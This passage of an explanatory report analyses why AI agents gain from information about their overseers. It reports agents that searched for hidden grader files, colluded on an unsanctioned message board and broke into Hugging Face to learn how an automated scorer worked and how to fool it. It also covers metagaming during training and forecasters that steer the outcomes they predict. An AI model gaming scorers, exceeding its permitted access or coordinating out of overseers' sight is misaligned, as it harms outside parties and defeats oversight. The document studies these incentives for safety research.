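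Training can make this kind of reasoning more common. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI, defines metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario the task describes, whether or not the reasoning is correct. During one stage of training for o3, an older OpenAI model, the share of alignment evaluations in which the model said its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. That stage aimed only to improve the model's abilities and included no alignment tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the trend, because in at least one test metagaming increased while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same.

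In another OpenAI test, the model learned that a score above a certain threshold would block its deployment. During training, it reasoned more and more about being in an evaluation. This reasoning didn't increase when the researchers reversed the rule so that a score below the threshold would block deployment. An information incentive would produce this pattern. Under the original rule, knowing how people would use the score could give the model a reason to answer badly on purpose, while under the reversed rule a good answer was best whether or not it knew. But a rule that punishes success is also strange enough that it might prompt such reasoning by itself, so the result isn't conclusive.

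More metagaming did not reliably mean better or worse behaviour. In one test, the model reasoned more about oversight as training went on, while its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it began. In another, later training cut metagaming from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. The OpenAI researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned to act well for better reasons or had stopped putting its reasoning about oversight into words. In ordinary use, they confirmed metagaming in only about 0.01% of conversations with an internal coding tool and 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns.

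### Noticing a test and looking for one

A model that has read many descriptions of evaluations may easily recognise a test without having sought any information about it. A rate of 96% therefore doesn't show that a model had an information incentive, or that it acted on one. Better evidence would be a model that used time or effort to learn about its overseers, and did so more often when what it learned could change its best choice.

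There are some signs that agents seek information about how they are evaluated. During o3's training, the model increasingly searched its environment for a grader it assumed was there, according to OpenAI researchers. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a test of finding obscure facts on the web and then decrypted the answers. Obtaining the answers took deliberate work beyond noticing the test. In July 2026, agents in another evaluation broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, apparently in large part to learn how their work was scored.

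## When does finding out require acting on the world?

The value of information does not depend on how an agent would get it. Some information arrives without the agent doing anything, like thunder before a storm or an announcement from the operator. To get other information, the agent has to buy it, search for it, or do something and watch the response. These actions use resources and have effects of their own.

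### Paying for information

An agent that maximises expected utility acquires information when it expects to gain more utility from using the information than it gives up to get it. Suppose the 80% forecast uses up 0.5 points' worth of computing time. The scheduler expects 7 points with the forecast, or 6.5 after subtracting the computing time, and 6 without it, so it gets the forecast.

When several pieces of information are available, the scheduler has to compare them rather than apply the rule to each one separately. If it could instead learn the exact plan for 1.8 points, that would be better than learning nothing, since the plan is worth 2. But it would leave the scheduler with 6.2 points, less than the 6.5 it would have with the forecast. Once the scheduler has the forecast, the plan adds only 1 point, so it should not get both.

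In the earlier cipher example, knowing both the calendar and the result of the operator's coin flip adds 2 points to the scheduler's score, but knowing only one of them adds nothing. If obtaining each one lowers the score by 0.5, then obtaining both gives 8 − 1 = 7 points, compared with 6 for obtaining neither and 5.5 for obtaining only one. A scheduler that evaluated each one separately would obtain neither.

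Acting to get information can also be risky. Suppose that searching the operator's files would reveal the plan but might crash the cluster and reduce the night's score to 0. The scheduler expects 8 points if the search succeeds and can get 6 without searching, so it should search only if the chance of a crash is below 25%. An agent that expects to score 0 without searching has no such limit, because a crash wouldn't lower its score.

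A local goal gives an agent little reason to cause harm outside its domain for its own sake, but it also gives the agent no reason to avoid harming other people as a side effect. For example, reading the operator's private messages might take almost no computing time, and the operator's loss of some privacy wouldn't change a score that counts only finished jobs.

### Improving the source

An agent can also act to make its observations more accurate, which is control for information. In the fitness-tracker example, upgrading the tracker's firmware would give the system a more accurate step count. The upgrade would improve fitness only by letting the system give better advice.

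In their 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues call this an "indirect" intervention incentive, or an incentive for information. It requires two paths from the variable to a utility:

- a directed path that passes through the decision
- another path that is not directed, and that is open given the decision and everything the agent observes

For the firmware, these are:

- firmware → step count → recommendation → fitness
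- firmware → step count ← physical activity → fitness

The first path lets the upgrade affect fitness by changing the recommendation. The second ensures that the step count gives the system relevant information. This second path is open because its arrows meet at the step count, which the system observes. Physical activity has a "direct" incentive instead, because its effect on fitness doesn't depend on the system's decision. Every variable worth controlling has at least one of these two kinds of incentive, and it can have both.

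The operator's care in filling in the calendar meets the same condition if the scheduler reads the calendar. Care affects the entry, which affects the choice of job, and the entry also connects care to the operator's plan. Making the operator careful every night would raise the calendar's accuracy from 80% to 100%, which is worth 1 point. Learning whether the operator was careful is worth only 0.2. The operator would still interrupt on half the nights, but the scheduler would know which ones.

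An agent that controls something outside its domain to get information is still exercising outside control, and the information is worth 1 point to the scheduler however it gets it. A polite reminder to update the calendar could be worth as much as a hidden microphone in the operator's office.

Deadlines limit this incentive. Suppose a permanent improvement to the calendar takes 3 points off a scheduler's score once, then adds 1 point every night. A scheduler scored only on tonight would refuse it, since it would lose 3 points to gain 1. If the score covered a month, the same improvement would add about 30 points for the 3 lost.

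### When asking changes the answer

So far, the scheduler has learned the plan without affecting it. Now suppose it can ask the operator directly. The operator always answers truthfully, but in 20% of cases where maintenance was planned, the question leads the operator to postpone it. The answer reflects any postponement.

On the half of nights with no maintenance planned, the scheduler runs the long job and earns 10. On the other half, the operator postpones the maintenance 20% of the time. The scheduler earns 10 if the operator postpones and 6 if not, which averages 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.8. Its expected score is therefore 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6.8 = 8.4, compared with 8 if it reads the plan silently.

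| What the scheduler does | Chance of a quiet night | Expected score before costs |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses without information | 50% | 6 |
| Asks but doesn't hear the answer | 60% | 6 |
| Reads the plan silently | 50% | 8 |
| Asks and hears the answer | 60% | 8.4 |

If both methods take the same resources, the scheduler prefers the intrusive one. The extra 0.4 points come from influence, but the scheduler benefits from a postponement only if it finds out about it. Without the answer, a 60% chance of a quiet night gives the long job an expected utility of exactly 6, no better than the short jobs.

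Someone watching the scheduler would see it ask a reasonable question and act on the reply. They could not tell from this whether it asked for the sake of the answer or for the chance of a postponement. In the diagram, the question adds an arrow from the scheduler's decision to the operator's later plan, which gives that plan an instrumental control incentive. (A prediction can also change what it predicts once people hear it, but here the question alone has the effect.)

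The scheduler would instead prefer to read the files silently if asking loses it over 0.4 points more than reading does. The question might also remind the operator of maintenance that could be done tonight. If this turns a fraction q of the quiet nights into interrupted ones, the expected score from asking is 8.4 − 2q, which is below 8 when q is more than 20%. Finally, the operator's answer might be less reliable than the files. If it is right with probability a, whatever the final plan, the expected score is 3.6 + 4.8a, so silent reading is better when a is below about 92%.

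None of these conditions depends on the operator's interests. A scheduler whose goal covers only tonight's work would ask to postpone maintenance even if the delay might damage the cluster next week.

### Dual control

Control engineers have studied actions with this double role since the early 1960s. They steer systems such as rockets and chemical plants by using measurements of a system's behaviour to adjust its inputs. A. A. Feldbaum observed that a controller with an uncertain model of the system must both direct it towards the objective and probe it, disturbing it to learn how it works so that later control improves. Feldbaum called this dual control. *Output Feedback Minimax Adaptive Control* (2024) equates it with the trade-off between exploration and exploitation in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards.

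According to *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015), ordinary adaptive control learns as it goes but is based only on past observations, while dual control also takes into account the observations each action would make possible.

To see the difference, suppose the night has two shifts and the scheduler chooses a job for each, with the usual scores. The operator follows one rule all night, either interrupting every long job or interrupting none, and the two rules are equally likely. A scheduler that considers only past observations starts with none, so it runs short jobs in the first shift. Those jobs reveal nothing about the rule, so it runs short jobs again in the second shift and scores 12 in total.

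A dual controller would start with the long job. This probe lowers the expected score for the first shift by 1 point, to 5, but reveals the rule. Knowing the rule raises the expected score for the second shift by 2 points, to 8, for a total of 13. With only one shift left, the scheduler would not probe, because there would be no later choice to improve.

Now suppose the operator announces the rule after the first shift whatever the scheduler does. The scheduler can run short jobs first and still use the announcement, for an expected score of 6 + 8 = 14. It no longer has any reason to test the operator, because its actions don't affect what it will know later.

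Control theorists say such a case has no dual effect, meaning that the controller's past actions don't affect how much uncertainty remains in its estimates. In certain standard problems without a dual effect, a controller can act on its best estimate as if it were certain, and engineers can design the estimator and the controller separately. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) takes a simple model of this kind and makes the quality of an observation depend on the system's state. The agent then has a reason to probe again, because it can get better observations by moving the system to a different state.

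Exact dual control is hard to compute because it treats the unknown features of the system as part of its state, which makes the enlarged system nonlinear even if the original was linear. Engineers have therefore developed many approximations. *Minimax optimal dual control* (2026) includes a simulation of a controller for an unstable system that starts in a region where the information from exploring isn't worth the disturbance. The controller does nothing for three time steps, then, once exploring is worthwhile, randomises its signal for one step and quickly learns the parameters it needs.

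### Learning what one can influence

Agents may also need to act to find out which parts of the world respond to them, because correlations can be misleading. Suppose the scheduler tends to message the operator on evenings when few people need the cluster, and the operator also tends to leave it running on those evenings. The messages would appear to prevent interruptions even if nobody read them. If the scheduler picked evenings at random to send messages, the misleading correlation would disappear.

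Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026), in *Discovering What You Can Control*, turn this idea into a procedure. They define an agent's sphere of influence as every observed variable o whose later distribution changes when someone sets the agent's action to some value u:

P(o later | do(action = u)) ≠ P(o later)

The "do" means the action is set from outside, which breaks any link between the action and its usual causes. The agent first follows a simple fixed policy for 80 runs, then takes completely random actions for another 80. A statistical test compares how much each variable typically changes in the two sets of runs. If a variable behaves the same way in both, the method treats it as outside the agent's influence, and the agent ignores it in later training. The procedure takes about 32,000 steps and is done only once.

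Liu and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots and similar control tasks, after adding up to 100 irrelevant variables to what the agent could observe. In 11 of 12 settings, the agent did about as well as one given the correct list of variables. On one task with 50 irrelevant variables, an agent scored 929 with the method, compared with 12 for an agent using all its observations.

They also tried a hidden process that influenced both the agent's actions and some of the irrelevant variables. A method that selected variables by their correlation with the actions had an accuracy score (F1) of 0.92 without the hidden process and 0.40 with it. The score for random probing stayed at about 0.95. The experiments were simulated, so random actions did no harm, and Liu and colleagues note that physical machines would need a protocol for exploring safely.

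Dropping the variables outside an agent's influence was harmless in these tests because they had no effect on the reward. But the scheduler's choice of job doesn't affect the operator's plan or calendar, so the procedure would remove both, and the scheduler would lose the 1 or 2 points they are worth.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing made a great effort to get outside information and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag.

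The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

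Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They had already worked out other ways to produce the correct flags. But after reading the paper that introduced ExploitGym, they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and fail them for not using the intended weakness. They wanted to know how the scorer worked so they could fool it, and they hoped to find clues in other ExploitGym runs stored on Hugging Face.

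To examine the reasons for joining, the investigators had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 participants that joined during the busiest hour. Each participant could have several apparent reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
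| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were meant to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60% of them, the main motive was to understand the scorer or get its code, and for about 30% it was to find solutions or records of other runs. METR adds that many agents were already very confident their tasks had no solution, so they had little reason to look for one.

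The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and they say the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts. It made errors they were slow to catch, and copies of it had taken part in the attack. They estimate that their data covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between July 7 and July 13. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training or later ones at OpenAI. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR says that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

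OpenAI put more emphasis on the agents' search for solutions. In July, it first said the models had looked for secret information they could use to cheat, after inferring that Hugging Face might hold solutions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on the same day as METR's findings, still calls looking up solutions "a primary driver". But it also reports that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct flag, because of their beliefs about the scorer. Both motives involve outside information that could raise a score, so the disagreement matters mainly for deciding whether the agents were studying their task or their overseer.

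### How well a local goal explains it

One would expect much of this behaviour from agents that cared only about passing their own tests. The scorer's rules lay outside the task but determined the result, so they were worth knowing. Agents with impossible tasks also had little to lose by searching. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models before the incident, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The harm to Hugging Face did not affect any agent's score.

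The agents also seem to have focused most on the overseer they thought would decide their score. METR found that they often reasoned about how to deceive the automated scorer, but rarely about how to avoid detection by people.

At least one agent explicitly weighed what it might learn from a test against the risk of running it. The test might have revealed more about the scorer, but the agent estimated that the result would help in fewer than 5% of cases and that the risk to its own submission might be over 20%. It cancelled the planned test minutes before submitting its work.

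The search was based on a mistake. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. This doesn't count against the explanation, because an agent's choices depend on what it believes an answer would be worth. So an agent can do a lot of damage looking for information it doesn't need.

Other behaviour is harder to explain by a local goal. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the rest of the group. In some cases, the results would reach the board only after the agent had submitted its work and stopped running, too late to improve its score. One agent that believed its record already disqualified it reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." That explains why it thought it had little to lose, but an agent that cared only about its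 own score would still have had nothing to gain. METR also saw agents share discoveries with no clear benefit to their own tasks, and did not notice any that tried to exploit the others' work without contributing.

OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began as a side effect of training models to work in teams, and it found that agents adopted goals from one another. A goal that covered every agent's score on ExploitGym would explain the sacrifices better. That goal would still be bounded, but its domain would be much larger than each agent's single assigned task.

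Habit may also explain some of the searching. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly looked for hidden files and evaluation code, and OpenAI found that training reinforced this behaviour. METR reports that agents often had no clear idea how attacking Hugging Face would help them and hoped to find something interesting. An agent with this habit might search whether or not the information was worth having. Activity was concentrated on unsolved tasks, which suggests that agents searched partly out of need, but agents that could solve their tasks would also have finished sooner and had less time to search.

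## Can a prediction change what it predicts?

Answering a question can change the world, just as asking the operator a question can change the operator's plan. Some AI safety researchers have proposed building advanced AI as an "oracle", a system that only answers questions. An oracle could have a very local goal, such as earning one point if its latest forecast turns out to be right. The events it forecasts lie outside the domain of that goal, and it seems to need only information from them.

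Suppose a forecaster has to say whether a bank will fail this month. Its diagram has three nodes:

- A → W → S
- A → S

A is the forecaster's answer, W is what happens to the bank, and S is the score, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The arrow from A to W exists only if people read the answer. If nobody does, the bank has a 30% chance of failing, whatever the forecaster says. If depositors read "survives", fewer of them withdraw their money, and the chance falls to 20%. If they read "fails", they rush to withdraw it, and the chance rises to 90%.

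| Answer | Does anyone read it? | Chance that the bank fails | Chance that the answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Survives" | No | 30% | 70% |
| "Fails" | No | 30% | 30% |
| "Survives" | Yes | 20% | 80% |
| "Fails" | Yes | 90% | 90% |

A forecaster whose forecasts are read gets the highest expected score by announcing failure. Doing so raises its accuracy by 10 percentage points and the bank's chance of failing from 20% to 90%. The forecaster isn't lying, since failure is 90% likely once depositors have read the announcement. Because the forecast has readers, a directed path runs from the answer through the bank to the score, so the forecaster can have an instrumental control incentive over whether the bank fails. Everitt and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2019 about a trusted system that predicts a company's bankruptcy and scares off its investors.

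The forecaster also gains from knowing how readers will react. Suppose it thinks depositors are 50% likely to ignore it. It then says "survives", which is right 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 80% = 75% of the time, while "fails" is right only 60% of the time. If it knew beforehand whether depositors would believe it, it would say "fails" when they would and "survives" when they wouldn't, and be right 80% of the time overall. The information is worth only 0.05 points to the forecaster, but it leads to bank failures that would not otherwise have happened.

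Other predictions tend to make themselves false. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a system that warns drivers about collisions, where a good warning prevents the crash it predicts. Accuracy is a poor goal for such a system. Suppose a crash is 80% likely without a warning, but only 10% likely if the driver hears one and brakes. A warning would be right 10% of the time and "no crash" would be right 20% of the time, so a system that maximised accuracy would say "no crash".

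### Answers that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed a "counterfactual oracle" to remove an oracle's incentive to influence events. A random device decides what happens to each answer. Usually, the oracle shuts down with a reward of 0, and people then read the answer. Occasionally, there is an "erasure", in which nobody ever sees the answer, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and then rewards the oracle for accuracy.

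In the bank diagram, the two arrows into the score disappear when people read the answer, because the reward is 0 whatever happens. After an erasure, the arrow from the answer to the bank disappears instead. The oracle therefore never has both a reason to influence the bank and a way to do it.

If erasures happen with probability e, "survives" has an expected score of 0.7e and "fails" has 0.3e, so the oracle predicts "survives" however rare erasures are. When depositors read that prediction, the chance of failure falls to 20%. The collision system would also warn the driver, because a crash is 80% likely without a warning. In both cases, the oracle still benefits from knowing as much as possible about the outside world.

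One drawback of the scheme is that the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, which can differ from what happens when people do. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company earned 70% of its original profit plus 60% of the prediction, so a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if people read a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero for unread predictions but not for those that people read.

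Another limitation is that the automatic system must be able to score the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure. People also cannot respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first might anticipate this and would then be predicting a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. Users may therefore have to go without an answer when they urgently need one.

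Feedback is also scarce, because the oracle learns only from erased answers. If one answer in a hundred is erased, collecting 500 scored examples takes about 50,000 questions. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model that the oracle plans with, so users don't lose real answers.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits the oracle to a short list of safe answers. This may stop it from persuading people to release it, but it doesn't stop self-fulfilling predictions. The bank forecaster can give only two answers and still prefers the harmful one. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not people hear it. The best answer to the bank question changes if people hear it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) still lists the effect of an oracle's advice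 on outcomes as a fundamental problem for such systems.

### Learning and steering

Predictions that influence their own targets are common outside AI safety too. A bank that considers a borrower risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, built a general theory of such cases. They write θ for the settings of a predictive model, D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using it, and ℓ for its error on one example z. The model's "performative risk" is its average error on the data it helps to create:

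PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower average error on the data that this model produces. The data change with the model being considered in the test for optimality, but stay fixed in the test for stability.

Both of the forecaster's answers, "survives" and "fails", are stable. Whichever one people read usually comes true, so the forecaster's record gives it no reason to switch. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the field, compares stable points to echo chambers for this reason. But only "fails" is optimal, because it is wrong 10% of the time, while "survives" is wrong 20% of the time.

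Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide performative risk into two parts. The first is a model's error under current conditions, which it can reduce by learning. The second is the change in that error when its predictions alter those conditions, which it can reduce by steering. Suppose the forecaster currently publishes "survives". Under those conditions, "fails" would be wrong 80% of the time. Publishing "fails" instead changes the conditions and lowers its error rate to 10%, and this drop of 70 percentage points comes entirely from steering.

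Retraining involves only the first part. A forecaster trained on months when nobody read its answers would learn to say "survives". If its developers published that answer and retrained it on the results, the bank would survive 80% of the time and the forecaster would keep saying "survives", because each round of training treats the data as fixed. A forecaster that chose its answer by predicting the consequences of publishing it would switch to "fails" at once.

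A second example, adapted from one by Perdomo and colleagues, shows that the optimal model can be less well calibrated than the stable one. A coin's chance of heads is 0.7 + 0.2θ, and the model predicts 0.5 + θ. (Half of the coins are biased towards tails in the same way.) If θ starts at 0, retraining moves it to 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and it settles at 0.25. The model then predicts heads with 75% confidence, and heads comes up 75% of the time. But the squared error is lowest when θ is one third. That model predicts heads with 83% confidence, although the true chance is only 77%. Overstating the chance of heads makes the coin more predictable, which lowers the error by more than the inaccuracy raises it.

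Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable point if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the error function is suitably curved. Under similar conditions, the stable model is also close to the optimal one. These results don't cover the bank forecaster, which can only switch between two answers.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, examined what happens when a model strongly influences what it predicts. Suppose the time people spend watching a video equals its quality, q, plus twice the predicted time, because the platform promotes videos with high predictions. Ordinary retraining then produces ever larger predictions. A penalty for large predictions can stop this. With a penalty of strength 3, each new prediction is (q + 2 × the old prediction) / 4, and the predictions settle at q/2. The model then ranks the videos by quality,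 but people watch each one for 2q, four times as long as predicted. If predictions affect watch time more for some videos than for others, the ranking can also be wrong.

Hardt's result is evidence that feedback doesn't have to make retraining unstable, but it doesn't apply to a system that takes its own influence into account when it chooses a prediction. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) suggests how such a system could arise even if nobody trained it to steer outcomes. A model might search through possible predictions for the one with the best expected score. Selection between competing models could favour those that happen to steer. A model trained only on historical data might also start steering once it knew that its predictions could affect the outcome.

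### Why an honest probability may not score best

The bank forecaster can say only "fails" or "survives", but letting it state a probability wouldn't solve the problem. Forecasters are often scored with "proper" scoring rules, which give the highest expected score for reporting one's true beliefs. This is guaranteed only if the report doesn't affect the outcome.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a bank run whose probability depends on a newspaper's published forecast, p:

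probability of a run = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all correct once published. But under a common proper scoring rule, which penalises the squared error, the forecaster does best by announcing that a run is certain, which makes it 94.6% likely. The expected penalty is then 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an honest forecast of 10% or 90%.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of smooth random relationships between forecasts and outcomes, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero. For questions with two outcomes, they found scoring rules that bring the best forecast arbitrarily close to honest, but the stakes then vary enormously with the probability. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can do this in general. Training that repeatedly treats the last outcome as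 fixed can lead to an honest forecast, but which one depends on the starting point.

Sometimes no public forecast can be correct, because publishing it changes the outcome. In the 1920s, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that public forecasts would always invalidate themselves. Three economists showed in 1954 that a correct forecast exists if outcomes respond continuously to forecasts, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example where the outcome changes abruptly instead. Policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast chance of an outbreak is above 50%, and distancing always prevents the outbreak, so any forecast above 50% is wrong. A forecast of 50% or less is also wrong, because without distancing there is always an outbreak.

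A forecaster could instead predict what will happen with and without distancing. Both predictions can be correct, because the forecast affects the outbreak only through the policy. But this gives the forecaster a reason to influence which policy people choose. In an example that Hudson takes from earlier work, one action has a 50% chance of a good outcome and another has a 25% chance. The forecaster can expect a higher score for predicting the second action's outcome, because it is less uncertain. The forecaster therefore does best by claiming that the first action has only a 20% chance, so that people choose the second.

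Hudson's remedy is to make two or more forecasters compete by scoring each on how much better it does than the others. Making the world more predictable then helps them all equally, so none gains from it. In a small simulation with eight possible actions, forecasters without this competition became more accurate about the actions the simulated decision-maker took and less accurate about actions in general. Competition prevented this and left the decision-maker better off. Boeken and colleagues propose either linking the forecaster's score to the decision-maker's goals or basing it on an unbiased estimate of the gap between the forecast and the true probabilities.

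### Experiments on learners that shift their own data

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike ran early experiments on whether systems would learn this kind of shortcut in training. They call a change in data that a learning system causes through its own behaviour "auto-induced distributional shift". They also distinguish an incentive that exists from one that training reveals to the learner. A system may be able to score higher by changing its users, but never learn to do so because its training doesn't account for later effects.

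In one test, an agent played the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. In this game, each player can cooperate or defect. Defecting earned the agent an extra half point in the current round but lost it a full point in the next. The training algorithm counted only the current round, so the agent was supposed to defect, and agents with ordinary training almost always did.

Adding population-based training, which trains many agents at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, changed the result. In large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, giving up points now for an easier next round. They made the same kind of sacrifice in a test where a deliberately bad prediction made later targets easier to predict. Each agent was still trained to look only one step ahead, but selection favoured agents that had benefited from their earlier moves.

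Cooperation had another cause besides selection over a longer period. An agent that usually cooperates has usually cooperated on its previous move, so cooperation can appear to bring an immediate reward. In three of five runs, a simple learning algorithm with no selection between agents kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, apparently because of this correlation. Giving an agent a goal that covers only the current step therefore does not guarantee that it will act as if only that step mattered.

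Krueger and colleagues also tried moving the agents between copies of the environment, so that each agent's investment in the future benefited another agent. This "context swapping" removed most of the unwanted behaviour in the two simple tests. It worked less well for some small populations, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Their third experiment simulated a news site. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who liked the top article became more likely to return. The recommender tried to predict which article each user would click. Population-based training made it accurate sooner, but also made users' interests change more and the mix of users change faster. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders trained this way had caused more change than equally accurate ones trained without it. Context swapping did not work well here. The researchers programmed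 the simulated users to react this way, so the experiment shows that some training methods exploit such reactions more than others, but it doesn't show that real readers have them.

*Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) reports experiments in which language models trained repeatedly on generated text drifted in quality, diversity and political lean. The drift depended on the human-written data. Harmful drift was greater when that data had a more varied vocabulary, and smaller when it was more varied in meaning or higher in quality. Political bias could grow, shrink or reverse. Models can shift their own training data in this way without having an incentive to do so.

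### Making people easier to predict

A recommender can become more accurate by learning what its users like or by making them more predictable, as *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) notes, citing the AI researcher Stuart Russell. Suppose a recommender is right about half of a site's users 90% of the time and about the other half 60% of the time, for an overall accuracy of 75%. If the second group gets bored and leaves, accuracy rises to 90%, even though its predictions about the first group are no better. The recommender could also become more accurate by changing the second group's tastes until they resemble the first group's.

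The click-maximising recommender that Everitt and colleagues analysed has an incentive to change users in this way. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied a closely related incentive to shift users' preferences so that they are easier to satisfy. They argue that systems trained to maximise long-term results have this incentive directly. In their simulations, a model could estimate how users' preferences would respond to a new recommender before it was deployed. Recommenders that stayed within a range of acceptable shifts avoided manipulation and still kept users engaged.

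Real users adapt to AI systems. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) cites laboratory studies in which people changed how they wrote prompts to get better results and became less willing to use a model after seeing it make mistakes. In records of real conversations, users tended to explore at first and later stick with what worked. Such habits could make people easier to predict even if the model had no incentive to encourage them. The same paper cites evidence that simulated users can behave quite differently from real ones, which weakens the case for relying on simulations like those of Krueger and Carroll.

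*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) also notes that an app's predictions may influence its existing users differently from the wider population. In the worst case, existing users behave as predicted while the population does the opposite, so the app's own data make its predictions look more accurate than they are. The paper also finds a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it. The bank forecaster faces a simple version of this trade-off, because if it always announces failure, it never observes what happens without that announcement.

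Rising accuracy alone can't show whether a recommender has learned about its users or changed them. Researchers could test this by keeping an old copy of the model and measuring how well it predicts the same users a year later. If the old copy has become more accurate, the users have changed, because the copy stayed the same. Comparing these users with similar people who saw posts in random order would help show whether the recommender caused the change. Neither test would show whether training favoured the change because it raised the score, or whether the change was a side effect of showing people what they already liked.

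## Is the incentive to know harmless, or a first step toward control?

A recommender can use what it learns about its users to serve them or to change them, and the scheduler can do the same with what it knows about its operator. Whether this knowledge leads to control depends in large part on whether the agent's actions can affect the variable it knows about.

### Knowledge without a route

An agent gains nothing by influencing a variable if no directed path runs from the agent's decision through that variable to the agent's utility. In that case, knowing about the variable can help the agent only by letting it adapt.

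This follows from the 2021 definition of an instrumental control incentive by Everitt and colleagues, which uses a nested counterfactual, meaning one "what if" inside another. Let V_d be the value that a variable V would have had if the agent had chosen d. Let U_{V_d} be the utility that would follow if V took that value while the agent's actual choice kept all its other effects. V has an instrumental control incentive if, under every optimal policy, some d gives

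E[U_{V_d}] ≠ E[U]

If the decision has no path to V, then V_d equals V for every d. If V has no path to the utility, changing V does not change the utility. In either case the two sides are equal, however much the agent knows.

In the original example, the scheduler would gain from controlling the operator's plan, but nothing it does can affect the plan. In their 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues compare such cases to wishing that gravity were weaker.

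The result covers only influence that serves the agent's goal. Even if every optimal policy changes some variable as a side effect, the definition deliberately excludes that change. Suppose long jobs overheat the office next door. A scheduler that doesn't know the plan runs short jobs every night, while one that knows it runs long jobs on half the nights. Learning the plan therefore makes the office hotter, even though the office's temperature isn't part of the scheduler's goal.

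A second argument for harmlessness is that an agent needs information about its overseers to obey them. An agent with no incentive to learn what its overseer wants would have no use for orders. Suppose the operator never interrupts, but forbids long jobs on half of all nights, and a forbidden job scores 0. The numbers are the same as before, so knowing what the operator wants is again worth 2 points, but the scheduler now earns them by obeying.

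This argument only justifies the scheduler knowing what an order is and sometimes what the operator meant by it, since obeying the order doesn't require knowing when the operator will next inspect the scheduler's work. But designers can't easily provide the first kind of knowledge without the second, because a model of a person good enough to interpret vague instructions will often predict other things about that person too.

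Much information reaches an agent without being sought, which also supports the harmless view. An agent that hears an announcement has not searched anyone's files or tested anyone's reactions. Getting information this way does no harm, but using it still could. If the scheduler reads in a note in its folder that the operator always grants requests for more time, it has learned this passively and can still act on it.

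### One fact with two uses

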